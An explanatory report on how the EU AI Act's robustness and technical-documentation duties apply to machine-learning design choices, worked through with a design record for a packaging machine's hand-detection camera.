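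Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) argues that the Act uses "robustness" for unintended disturbances, such as noise, distribution shift or a dirty lens, and "cybersecurity" for deliberate ones. On this reading, a model's accuracy under a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack is evidence of cybersecurity rather than robustness.

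This division can be difficult to apply to the packaging machine. Dust on the lens clearly belongs under paragraph 4. A worker who tapes over the lens acts deliberately, which suggests paragraph 5, but a person employed to run the machine is hardly an unauthorised third party. Paragraph 4 also mentions faults that arise when people interact with the system. The maker would be wise to test the machine with the lens taped over and report the result under both paragraphs.

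### "Appropriate" or "as resilient as possible"

It is unclear how much robustness Article 15 requires. If "appropriate" in paragraph 1 applies to the whole article, a provider only has to reach a level that suits the risk. Nolte and colleagues prefer a stricter reading, in which paragraph 4 spells out what paragraph 1 means, so that an appropriate level is the highest possible.

Nolte and colleagues then soften this considerably, because other articles require providers to take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, and to balance the requirements against each other, and allow a residual risk if it is low enough. They infer a slightly lower standard for attacks, where the text requires only that systems be "resilient", because a provider has less control over attackers than over faults in its own system.

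Nobody could apply the strict reading literally, because a provider can nearly always gain some robustness by using more data, more computation or a larger network. Doing so may reduce clean accuracy, which the same article also protects. Once the provider has to balance robustness against accuracy, the two readings mostly lead to the same design.

The strict and lenient readings differ more in what the provider has to explain. A provider might find, as Ruan and colleagues did, that its CNN handles corrupted pictures better when trained with SGD than with Adam, but stay with Adam. It would need a good reason for that choice under the strict reading, but under the lenient one it would only have to show that the Adam model was good enough.

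Nolte and colleagues also point out that the Act doesn't define "consistent" performance or "lifecycle". If a provider retrains its model every month, the model's robustness could vary by several points because of the random seed alone, as in D'Amour and colleagues' tests. The provider couldn't tell from the Act whether that variation is acceptable.

The duties apply to the whole system, while most research tests only the model. Nolte and colleagues conclude that a provider must assess each component separately and then combine the results. For the packaging machine, the provider would have to assess the camera, the controller, the lens check and the network.

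### What Annex IV asks for

The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation must be clear and complete enough for an authority to judge whether the system complies. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must create and independent assessors must accept.

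The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents. These points bear most directly on design:

| Point | What the provider must describe | Example for the packaging machine |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Development steps, including any pre-trained system and how the provider changed it | A network pre-trained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned on pictures of the belt |
| 2(b) | Key design choices with rationale and assumptions, what the system optimises for, the relevance of its parameters, and trade-offs | A small CNN, chosen because it can classify four pictures before the deadline |
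| 2(c) | How the software components fit together, and the computing resources used | The path from camera to controller, and hours of training |
| 2(g) | Test procedures and data, measures of accuracy and robustness, test logs, and dated, signed reports | Missed hands with a clean lens and with a dirty one |
| 4 | Why the performance measures suit the system | Counting misses per hand entry and not per picture |
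| 6 | Relevant changes over the system's lifecycle | Retraining with a different weight decay |

Annex IV doesn't mention optimisers or hyperparameters. "What the system is designed to optimise for" refers to the training goal expressed by the loss function, not to the optimiser. The meaning of "parameters" is less clear. It makes more sense to read the word as the inputs and settings that noticeably affect the results than as a network's weights, its usual meaning in machine learning, because nobody could explain the relevance of 26 million weights one by one.

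There is evidence that a training setting can be a "key" design choice for a model that has to withstand attacks, although a provider could argue otherwise. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, weight decay alone made a difference of almost 6 points, more than many changes of architecture achieve.

The list requires a rationale but doesn't expressly require the provider to document rejected alternatives or failed trials. Without those, an assessor can check that the provider gave a reason but will struggle to judge whether it is a good one.

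### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I.

A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. For example, a company that launches a credit-scoring model in November 2027 can keep selling it to banks without Annex IV documentation. If the company replaces the model's decision trees with a neural network in 2028, all the duties apply. It is less clear whether retraining the same design on newer data counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change.

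The exemption gives companies a reason to keep an old design unchanged, even when a change would make it more robust. A dated record of the design is also useful before any duty applies, because a company claiming the exemption may have to show that the design has not changed.

### Machines, medical devices, aircraft and cars

The Act's duties apply directly to products listed in Section A of Annex I, but to those in Section B only through each sector's own rules.

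| Product | How the duties on robustness and documentation reach it |
|---|---|
| Medical devices (Section A) | Directly, with one set of documents for the AI Act and medical-device law |
| Machinery (Section B since July 2026) | Through new requirements in the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Aircraft and road vehicles (Section B) | Through sector rules, in which the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account |

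The Commission may still reduce the AI Act's duties for medical devices. By August 2027 it has to specify where a product law in Section A already gives equal or better protection, and it may then limit the matching duties, which can include the articles on documentation and robustness.

The online guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes the protection for machinery as moved rather than dropped. The Commission must add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 11 and 15. The Commission's drafting will determine whether they repeat Annex IV's wording on rationale and trade-offs.

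The packaging machine's camera is meant to prevent injuries, so it fits the Act's new definition of a safety component, even though the maker bases its safety claim on the metal guard. The camera will be high-risk if machinery law also requires an independent assessment. The maker can't be sure of the exact requirements yet, but the safest way to prepare is to keep a file that follows Annex IV.

The aviation rules have a weaker link to the Act. The 2026 regulation added the same sentence to seven articles of the civil aviation law, under which the Commission must take the Act's requirements "into account" when it writes rules for AI safety components. The aviation authorities keep their own procedures for approving aircraft.

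Britain has no equivalent law. In 2023 its National Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies abroad published voluntary guidelines for secure AI development, which are more specific about training than Annex IV. The agencies advise developers to weigh the architecture, training algorithm and hyperparameters against the threat model, and to reconsider these choices as security research advances. They also suggest considering whether adversarial training is worthwhile.

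### A ban that already covers training and architecture

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Even a provider that did not intend its system for such use breaks this rule if the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the material a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

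The European Parliament and Council list cleaning the training data, refusal training and external filters as examples of safeguards. They consider safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A provider therefore needs test results, because a description of its refusal training wouldn't show that it works.

The rule covers only output that people can obtain without "significant technical modification" of the system. This limit could be disputed for models with public weights. Kim and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a language model's refusals. If an image model's refusals weaken as easily, a court will have to decide whether routine fine-tuning counts as a significant modification.

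### General-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have had their own documentation duty since August 2025. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires them to describe how they trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, including at least the contents listed in Annex XI. That list closely resembles point 2(b) of Annex IV and covers the training methods, the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the model is designed to optimise for, and the relevance of its parameters. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as carrying systemic risk, must also describe their evaluations and any adversarial testing.

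The duty to document a model's design under Article 53 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply to models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights, unless they carry systemic risk. This exemption is awkward because such models depend most on their built-in safeguards, and Article 53 doesn't require providers to explain how they designed those safeguards.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a form for this documentation. In the copy published by the compliance company Dastra, the recommended length for the architecture description is 20 words, which is enough to say that a model is a transformer but not to explain why. In the next item, developers describe the key design specifications, "including rationale and assumptions made", to give basic insight into the design.

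According to the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, providers should proactively share the information meant for companies that build on the model. Authorities receive their part only when the EU's AI Office requests it for a stated purpose. A poor rationale for a provider's design choices could therefore go unread by officials for years.

### Standards that are not ready

Technical standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into testable specifications. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for separate specifications on robustness and cybersecurity, originally due in April 2025.

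CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that, to save time, a standard could skip its final vote if the earlier consultation, called the enquiry, went well. Comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version, so the first editions may contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

EN 18286, a standard for quality management, is finished. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force to 14 October. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still lists the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and the evaluation of computer vision as under development. The cybersecurity draft reached the enquiry stage only in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

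Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider should check for that reference before relying on EN 18286.

The delay makes the provider's own reasoning more important, because Annex IV requires a list of the harmonised standards applied or, if there are none, a detailed description of the solutions used to meet the requirements. The delay also prevents some makers of Section A products from avoiding an independent assessment. Some product laws let them skip this assessment if they apply harmonised standards, but the Act allows this only if they have also applied standards or official common specifications covering all its requirements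 for high-risk systems, including robustness.

A high-risk system also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements in general. That may be enough legally, but a team still has to attack its model to find out whether it withstands adversarial examples.

### How VDE SPEC 90012 grades robustness

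VDE SPEC 90012 is a voluntary German specification that grades AI products from A to G, much like an energy label. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Peylo, Slama and colleagues, 2022) sets out its tables. Table R1 has eight questions, called indicators, about robustness and reliability by design.

R1.1 asks whether the developer has defined the conditions in which the system should work. For an A, the description must be complete, published, and well understood by users, auditors, regulators and everyone else concerned. R1.2 asks whether the data suit those conditions, with documented checks of completeness, correctness and labelling. R1.3 deals with the quality of development and is the indicator closest to Annex IV's demand for a rationale:

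| Grade | What R1.3 requires |
|---|---|
| A | As for B, with live tests that also cover foreseeable situations outside the intended conditions |
| B | As for C, but with live tests that cover the intended conditions |
| C | As for D, plus a justified testing strategy |
| D | As for E, plus tests within the intended conditions, which may be simulated |
| E | As for F, plus justified measures of performance and a justified training objective |
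| F | A justification of the approach and the models used |
| G | None of this |

A developer who explains the choice of architecture but tests nothing gets an F, the second-lowest grade. This order is sensible because the higher grades depend on evidence from conditions like those in which the model will be used.

Other indicators depend more on documentation than on performance. R1.6, on attacks, gives an A if the developer has defined its security measures, including those taken during training, and documented them with the product. The rating could stay at A even if the next attack broke the defence. R1.4 covers robustness to changing environments and outliers but sets no minimum accuracy under those conditions.

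To combine the grades, an assessor converts them to scores from 0 for A to 6 for G, takes the average and rounds it. Suppose a developer gets an A for R1.1, an A for R1.2 and a G for R1.3, having justified nothing about the model. For these three indicators alone, the average is

$$\frac{0+0+6}{3}=2$$

which is a C. With all eight indicators, seven As and one G average 0.75, which rounds to 1, a B. A product could therefore earn a B for robustness by design with a G for R1.4, which means that it isn't robust to changing conditions at all.

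The specification can prevent this by marking an indicator as a necessary condition, so that a G for that indicator makes the whole group a G. However, none of the eight indicators in R1 appears to be marked this way. A buyer should ask for the individual grades, and can set a minimum for each one that matters. Peylo and colleagues leave such minimums to companies and governments.

### Who decides how much robustness is enough

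Suppose two makers of packaging machines write complete files under Annex IV. One accepts 1 missed hand in 1,000 entries and the other accepts 10. Neither Article 15 nor Annex IV sets a limit that the second machine would exceed. Both machines could get the same grade under VDE SPEC 90012, and ISO/IEC 24029 has no pass mark either. An authority could still object that the second maker's remaining risk is unacceptable, but it would have to base its case on the harm a missed hand could cause and on what other machines achieve.

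Article 15 only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness, so the provider also chooses the measure. That choice can change which of two models ranks as more robust. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers often measure robustness by how much accuracy drops under a disturbance. Suppose a dirty lens reduces model A's accuracy from 95% to 75% and model B's from 80% to 65%. B looks more robust by this measure because it loses 15 points while A loses 20, although A is more accurate in both conditions.

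The required level also changes over time, because providers must take account of the state of the art. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers therefore have to reassess the appropriate level regularly. A design that was defensible in 2026 may need a new justification in 2029 if a better method has become standard. Reassessment is much easier if the provider has recorded the figure it chose, the harm that figure was meant to prevent and the alternatives available at the time.

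## Writing the justification for a design choice

A design record is a dated entry that states a design choice, its alternatives, the evidence and who approved it. The engineers who chose a learning rate may have left the company by the time the model fails to detect a hand in a camera image, and nobody can work out their reasons from the weights.

Software teams have kept similar notes, called architecture decision records, for years. Nogueira, Silva and Conte (2026) compared several templates for them in *One Size Fits All?*. The best-known short template, which M. Nygard proposed in 2011, takes three to five paragraphs under four headings: status, context, decision and consequences. In one example, a team decides to get its food data from an outside service instead of building its own database. Under consequences, the team notes that its product will fail whenever the service does.

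When 33 software engineering students tried Nygard's template for decision records and a more detailed one called MADR, Nygard's got the higher overall score for comprehension, ease of use and willingness to recommend it. That doesn't show which template is more useful to an engineer two years later, but ease of use matters because teams often give up on keeping records. *Context Matters* (2026) cites a study of more than 900 code repositories in which about half of those with decision records held fewer than five.

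Four headings are too few for a trained model, because the choice depends on measurements that a reader must be able to check. A design record needs these entries:

1. The requirement that the choice has to meet.
2. The options considered.
3. The choice.
4. The evidence, with the number of runs and the data used.
5. The settings, and the range searched for each.
6. The trade-off accepted.
7. The remaining risk.
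8. The approver, who should be a named person with the power to refuse.
9. The event that reopens the decision.

The team should write the requirement, the options and the search ranges before the first trial and the rest afterwards, and date each part.

A record should also name the earlier decisions it depends on, because a change to one of them is the most likely reason to reopen it. Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer (2026), in *Premise Recovery in Software Design*, call an earlier decision a premise if reversing it would force a review of the later one. They collected 1,060 decision records and studied 60 closely. Of 58 premises, 16 were not mentioned in the record that depended on them, so a search for references would have missed them.

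A language model could help with the search. The best one in the original test plan found 85% of the premises, though about a third of its suggestions were wrong. The problem may also be rarer than it sounds, since Sandulu and colleagues found only two or three records still in force after a premise had been replaced. But they searched thoroughly in fewer than half the possible cases, and naming the premises takes one line.

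### A completed record

This record, with illustrative figures, covers the packaging machine's classifier.

| Entry | Design record 12: hand classifier |
|---|---|
| Dates | Plan 2 March 2026, results 20 April, approval 27 April |
| Requirement | At most 1 missed hand in 1,000 entries with a clean lens and usual light. At most 2 in 1,000 with dirt on up to 10% of the picture, light between 200 and 1,000 lux, or both. At most 1 false stop per shift. Answer within 100 ms. |
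| Depends on | Record 4 (the metal guard stays), record 7 (lens and light checks), record 9 (camera and processor) |
| Options considered | Small CNN at 20 ms per picture, trained with SGD or Muon. Large CNN at 60 ms per picture, trained with SGD. |
| Choice | Small CNN, pre-trained on ImageNet, then trained with SGD at a learning rate of 0.02. The machine runs only while the model puts the chance of a hand below 0.04%. Above that, the model abstains from answering "clear" and the machine stops. |
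| Settings and search range | Learning rate 0.001 to 0.3 for SGD and 0.0001 to 0.1 for Muon. Weight decay 0.00001 to 0.01 (chosen: 0.0005). Threshold 0.01% to 1%. Thirty trials for each of the three options, all in log 12. Momentum 0.9 and batch size 128 throughout. |
| Evidence for the choice | 4,000 validation entries with dirt and poor light, five seeds per option, thresholds set to give 0.6 false stops per shift. Misses per 1,000: SGD 1.1, Muon 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between seeds. |
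| Rejected alternative | The large CNN missed 4 in 1,000. It is better on a single picture but can classify only one before the deadline, while the small CNN can classify four. |
| Final test | New volunteers, one finished model. Clean lens: 2 misses in 6,500 entries. Dirt and light at their limits: 3 in 4,000. False stops: 19 in 30 shifts. |
| Trade-off accepted | A threshold of 0.02% would cut misses on the validation entries from 1.1 to 0.6 in 1,000 but cause 1.8 false stops per shift. |
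| Remaining risk | The final test can't rule out 17 missed hands a year. In a day of trying, two engineers found a glove with a carton print that the camera missed 7 times in 50. The guard has to protect these hands. |
| Approver | Head of product safety (name and signature), who did not work on the model |
| Reopen if | Anyone retrains the model or changes the camera, the processor or a carton design; false stops exceed 1 per shift over a week; the start-up test fails with a clean lens; or record 4, 7 or 9 changes. |

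An assessor can check the final test results with a calculator. Two misses in 6,500 entries is a rate of 0.3 in 1,000, but a model with a higher true rate could have achieved this by chance. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below 0.97 in 1,000, just inside the limit of 1. The same calculation gives upper bounds of 1.94 misses in 1,000 for the harder conditions and 0.93 false stops per shift. All three bounds assume that entries or stops are independent, which is doubtful if some volunteers' hands are harder to recognise than others'. An assessor should therefore ask how many volunteers took part, which the record omits.

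The team kept SGD, the optimiser it knew, because Muon's lead of 0.1 is smaller than the standard error of the difference, about 0.2. It doesn't claim that SGD is better. Weighing missed hands against false stops gave a threshold of 0.1%, but the model missed 3 hands in 1,000 at that value, so the team lowered it.

The entry on the rejected network will matter most if the factory buys a faster processor. At 20 ms per picture, the large CNN could also classify four pictures in time, so the reason for rejecting it would no longer apply. A later engineer who knew only which network was chosen would have no reason to reconsider the large CNN.

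### The same choice, badly recorded

Suppose the maker had written only this: "Standard CNN, default settings, good accuracy. Stops when it detects a hand."

| Wording | What an assessor could not verify |
|---|---|
| "Standard CNN" | Which network it is, whether it can answer within 100 ms, and whether the team tried another |
| "Default settings" | Which values the team used, since defaults differ between software packages and versions, and whether anyone tuned them |
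| "Good accuracy" | Whether the figure counts pictures or hand entries, how dirty the lens was, how many entries there were, and whether they also helped to choose the model |
| "Detects a hand" | The threshold, and how many false stops it causes |
| No date or approver | Whether the requirement came before the results, and who accepted the remaining misses |
| No remaining risk or reopening event | Whether the model depends on the guard, and whether the test still applies after a change of camera |

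"Good accuracy" is the most misleading phrase, because a model that labels every picture "clear" would be right on 99.93% of a shift's pictures. "Default settings" could also hide a large loss of performance, as unexplained weight decay values did in adversarial training.

Both records could describe the same model, so the weak one doesn't make the machine more dangerous today. But with only the weak record, the factory can't tell whether the machine is safe, and the next team will have to repeat the tests.

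### Logs, model cards and assurance cases

The learning rate of 0.02 would appear in several documents, but the reason for choosing it belongs in the design record. The experiment log would only list the rate among 90 trials, with the settings, seed and scores for each.

A model card is a short description of a model for people who may use it. Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025), in *TechOps*, describe it as a template for a model's intended use, performance and limitations. The packaging machine's card should give the limits on dirt and light and the rates at which the model misses hands, but most buyers have no use for the learning rate. Lucaj and colleagues offer longer templates, based on the EU's AI Act, that include hyperparameters. They recommend leaving each version of the documents unchanged so that people can reconstruct past results.

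An assurance case is a structured argument from a claim to the evidence for it. When the claim is that a system is safe, engineers call it a safety case. AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building one for a machine-learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with its own part of the argument. For the packaging machine, the part on model learning would run like this:

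1. The top claim is that the team developed the hand classifier adequately.
2. Two further claims support it: the classifier meets its safety requirements on internal test data, and the team's approach was appropriate.
3. The claim about the approach needs three more: the type of model suits the requirements, the team tuned its parameters properly, and the development process was sound.
4. The evidence for these three is the model development log, in which developers must justify every key decision and explain its effect on performance or robustness.

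Record 12 could serve as an entry in that log. It is more detailed than AMLAS seems to require. In one of the guidance's examples, a developer notes only that a threshold keeps false positives below a chosen number. An assessor reading that note would not know what other thresholds the developer tried or how many real cases the chosen threshold misses.

Three of the claims therefore depend on a log that the developers write themselves. The safeguard is the next stage, verification, which must be sufficiently independent of development and use data the developers have not seen.

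The full method takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence from the process. A small manufacturer may need to do less, because Hawkins and colleagues accept that a backup without machine learning can reduce what must be shown about the model. The packaging machine's guard is such a backup.

*capAI*, a March 2022 procedure for checking AI systems against the draft AI Act, uses a 40-item checklist for its internal review. Item 15 covers whether the team assessed its choice of model for robustness, among other things, and item 19 covers the justification of the hyperparameters. A team can complete both items with a design record, but it could also tick them off with a sentence each.

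### How complete documentation is in practice

Most published models come with little explanation of how their developers trained them. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, each with more than 100 downloads. A program turned the information on each model's page into a standard inventory. The inventories included hyperparameters for 25% of the models, technical limitations for 17% and a safety risk assessment for 10%.

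These figures are probably too low. The program found no statement of intended use for any of the almost 98,000 models, but many such statements exist. *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched 18 popular model cards for sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse and found them in 12. Popular cards may be better than most, but that can't explain a count of zero, so the program must have missed information.

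Studies of the cards themselves also found gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) analysed 100 cards. More than 90% covered the architecture, and about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. The cards used 947 different section titles, which makes them hard to compare. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found that about 80% of the models it examined came with no details of the training process.

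A card can name an architecture without giving any reason for choosing it, so even the 90% figure is weak evidence of how many developers justify their choices. When Lucaj and colleagues interviewed 15 people, mostly from industry, they found that some developers did not understand why they should record hyperparameters at all.

### Whether documents change decisions

There is little evidence that better documents lead to better decisions. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) describes an experiment in which 235 people wrote an email recommending or rejecting an AI system, using either a short card or a long report on its risks and benefits. Developers wrote better emails with the card, and 58% of developers and 58% of compliance experts preferred it. Some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions. The scores measured the quality of the emails, which can be high even when the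 recommendation is wrong.

Good documentation isn't a reliable sign of a good model. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, some well-documented models performed well and others did not, and the scores on the model cards often differed from those the researchers measured. A buyer should therefore still test the model, using the card to decide what to test.

The most encouraging result concerns records that a team keeps for itself. Nogueira and colleagues cite a case study of a company where introducing decision records made the team more satisfied and less dependent on individual memory. That benefits the team, but it isn't evidence of safer products. The case for design records still rests mainly on the argument that people can't check the reasons for a choice unless someone has written them down.

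### Reasons written after the event

Engineers often settle on a design first and look for reasons later. *capAI* warns that managers and data scientists under time pressure may be tempted to rationalise a model's performance afterwards, so it calls for success criteria to be set before development starts. Language models have made rationalising easier because they can write a plausible reason for any choice in seconds. In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), practitioners reported using AI to produce decision records, but insisted that people must supply the judgement behind them.

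Dated entries are a partial answer. *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which Sotiropoulos wrote for the British government, recommends automatic logs of training runs, data changes and parameter adjustments. For critical systems with compliance duties, it suggests storage that nobody can overwrite. An assessor can then check that the plan of 2 March was written before the first trial. A dishonest team could still run trials on another computer before writing its plan, so the assessor should compare the log with the team's computing bills.

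Reproducible runs are a stronger check, because they let an assessor test the result instead of relying on the maker's account of it. If the maker keeps the code, data and seeds, the assessor can retrain the small CNN with new seeds. If the new runs average 3 misses in 1,000 and the record reports 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the assessor has good reason to doubt the record. Retraining a large language model would cost too much, but the assessor can still repeat the final tests on the finished model.

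None of this proves that the stated reason was the real one. For safety, that matters less than whether the stated reason is sound. If the small CNN misses fewer hands, it is the right choice even if the engineers first picked it because they had used it before.

### Paperwork in place of testing

Erfan and colleagues give the clearest example of documentation that looks complete but contains little information. Practically every model had its description field filled in, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions (0.22%) contained more than placeholder text. The program may again have caused part of this, but an organisation that counted filled fields would still have scored almost all of these models as fully described.

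Records also take time that the team could spend on testing. Lucaj and colleagues' interviewees thought that developers would mainly log information if software collected it while they worked. Collecting the experiment log this way works well and leaves people to write only the reasons. A team can also write records only for choices that could affect whether the model meets a requirement. For the packaging machine, the team needs a record for the threshold, but not for the names of the data files.

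An assessor can discourage empty paperwork by starting with the results. In record 12, the other rows of the table would be worth very little without the row for the final test.

### What to publish and what to keep confidential

Mamirov and colleagues note that openness about training methods, data or architecture can give away a commercial advantage. Lucaj and colleagues advise companies to describe the model's type and architecture but allow them to leave out business-critical details such as fine-tuning strategies and optimisation methods. These omissions are reasonable in a public document, but in an assessor's copy they would remove some of the choices that most affect robustness.

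Attackers can benefit too, since the training settings would help them build a closer substitute model. Record 12 would be even more useful to them because it includes the glove that the camera often misses.

*capAI* deals with this by splitting the documents. The internal review stays restricted, although a company may disclose it to business partners under contract or as evidence in a legal dispute. A separate scorecard gives outsiders a summary without competitive or sensitive information. The packaging machine's maker could publish the limits on dirt and light with the rates of missed hands, and show the full record to auditors under a confidentiality agreement. The auditors also need access to the model and the log, because without them they can check only whether the record is internally consistent.

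The glove with a carton print is the hardest case. A worker may wear one by chance if the maker keeps the problem secret, but an impatient worker may buy one if the maker announces it. The maker should tell each factory's safety officer, who can ban these gloves, and rely on the guard to protect anyone who wears one anyway.
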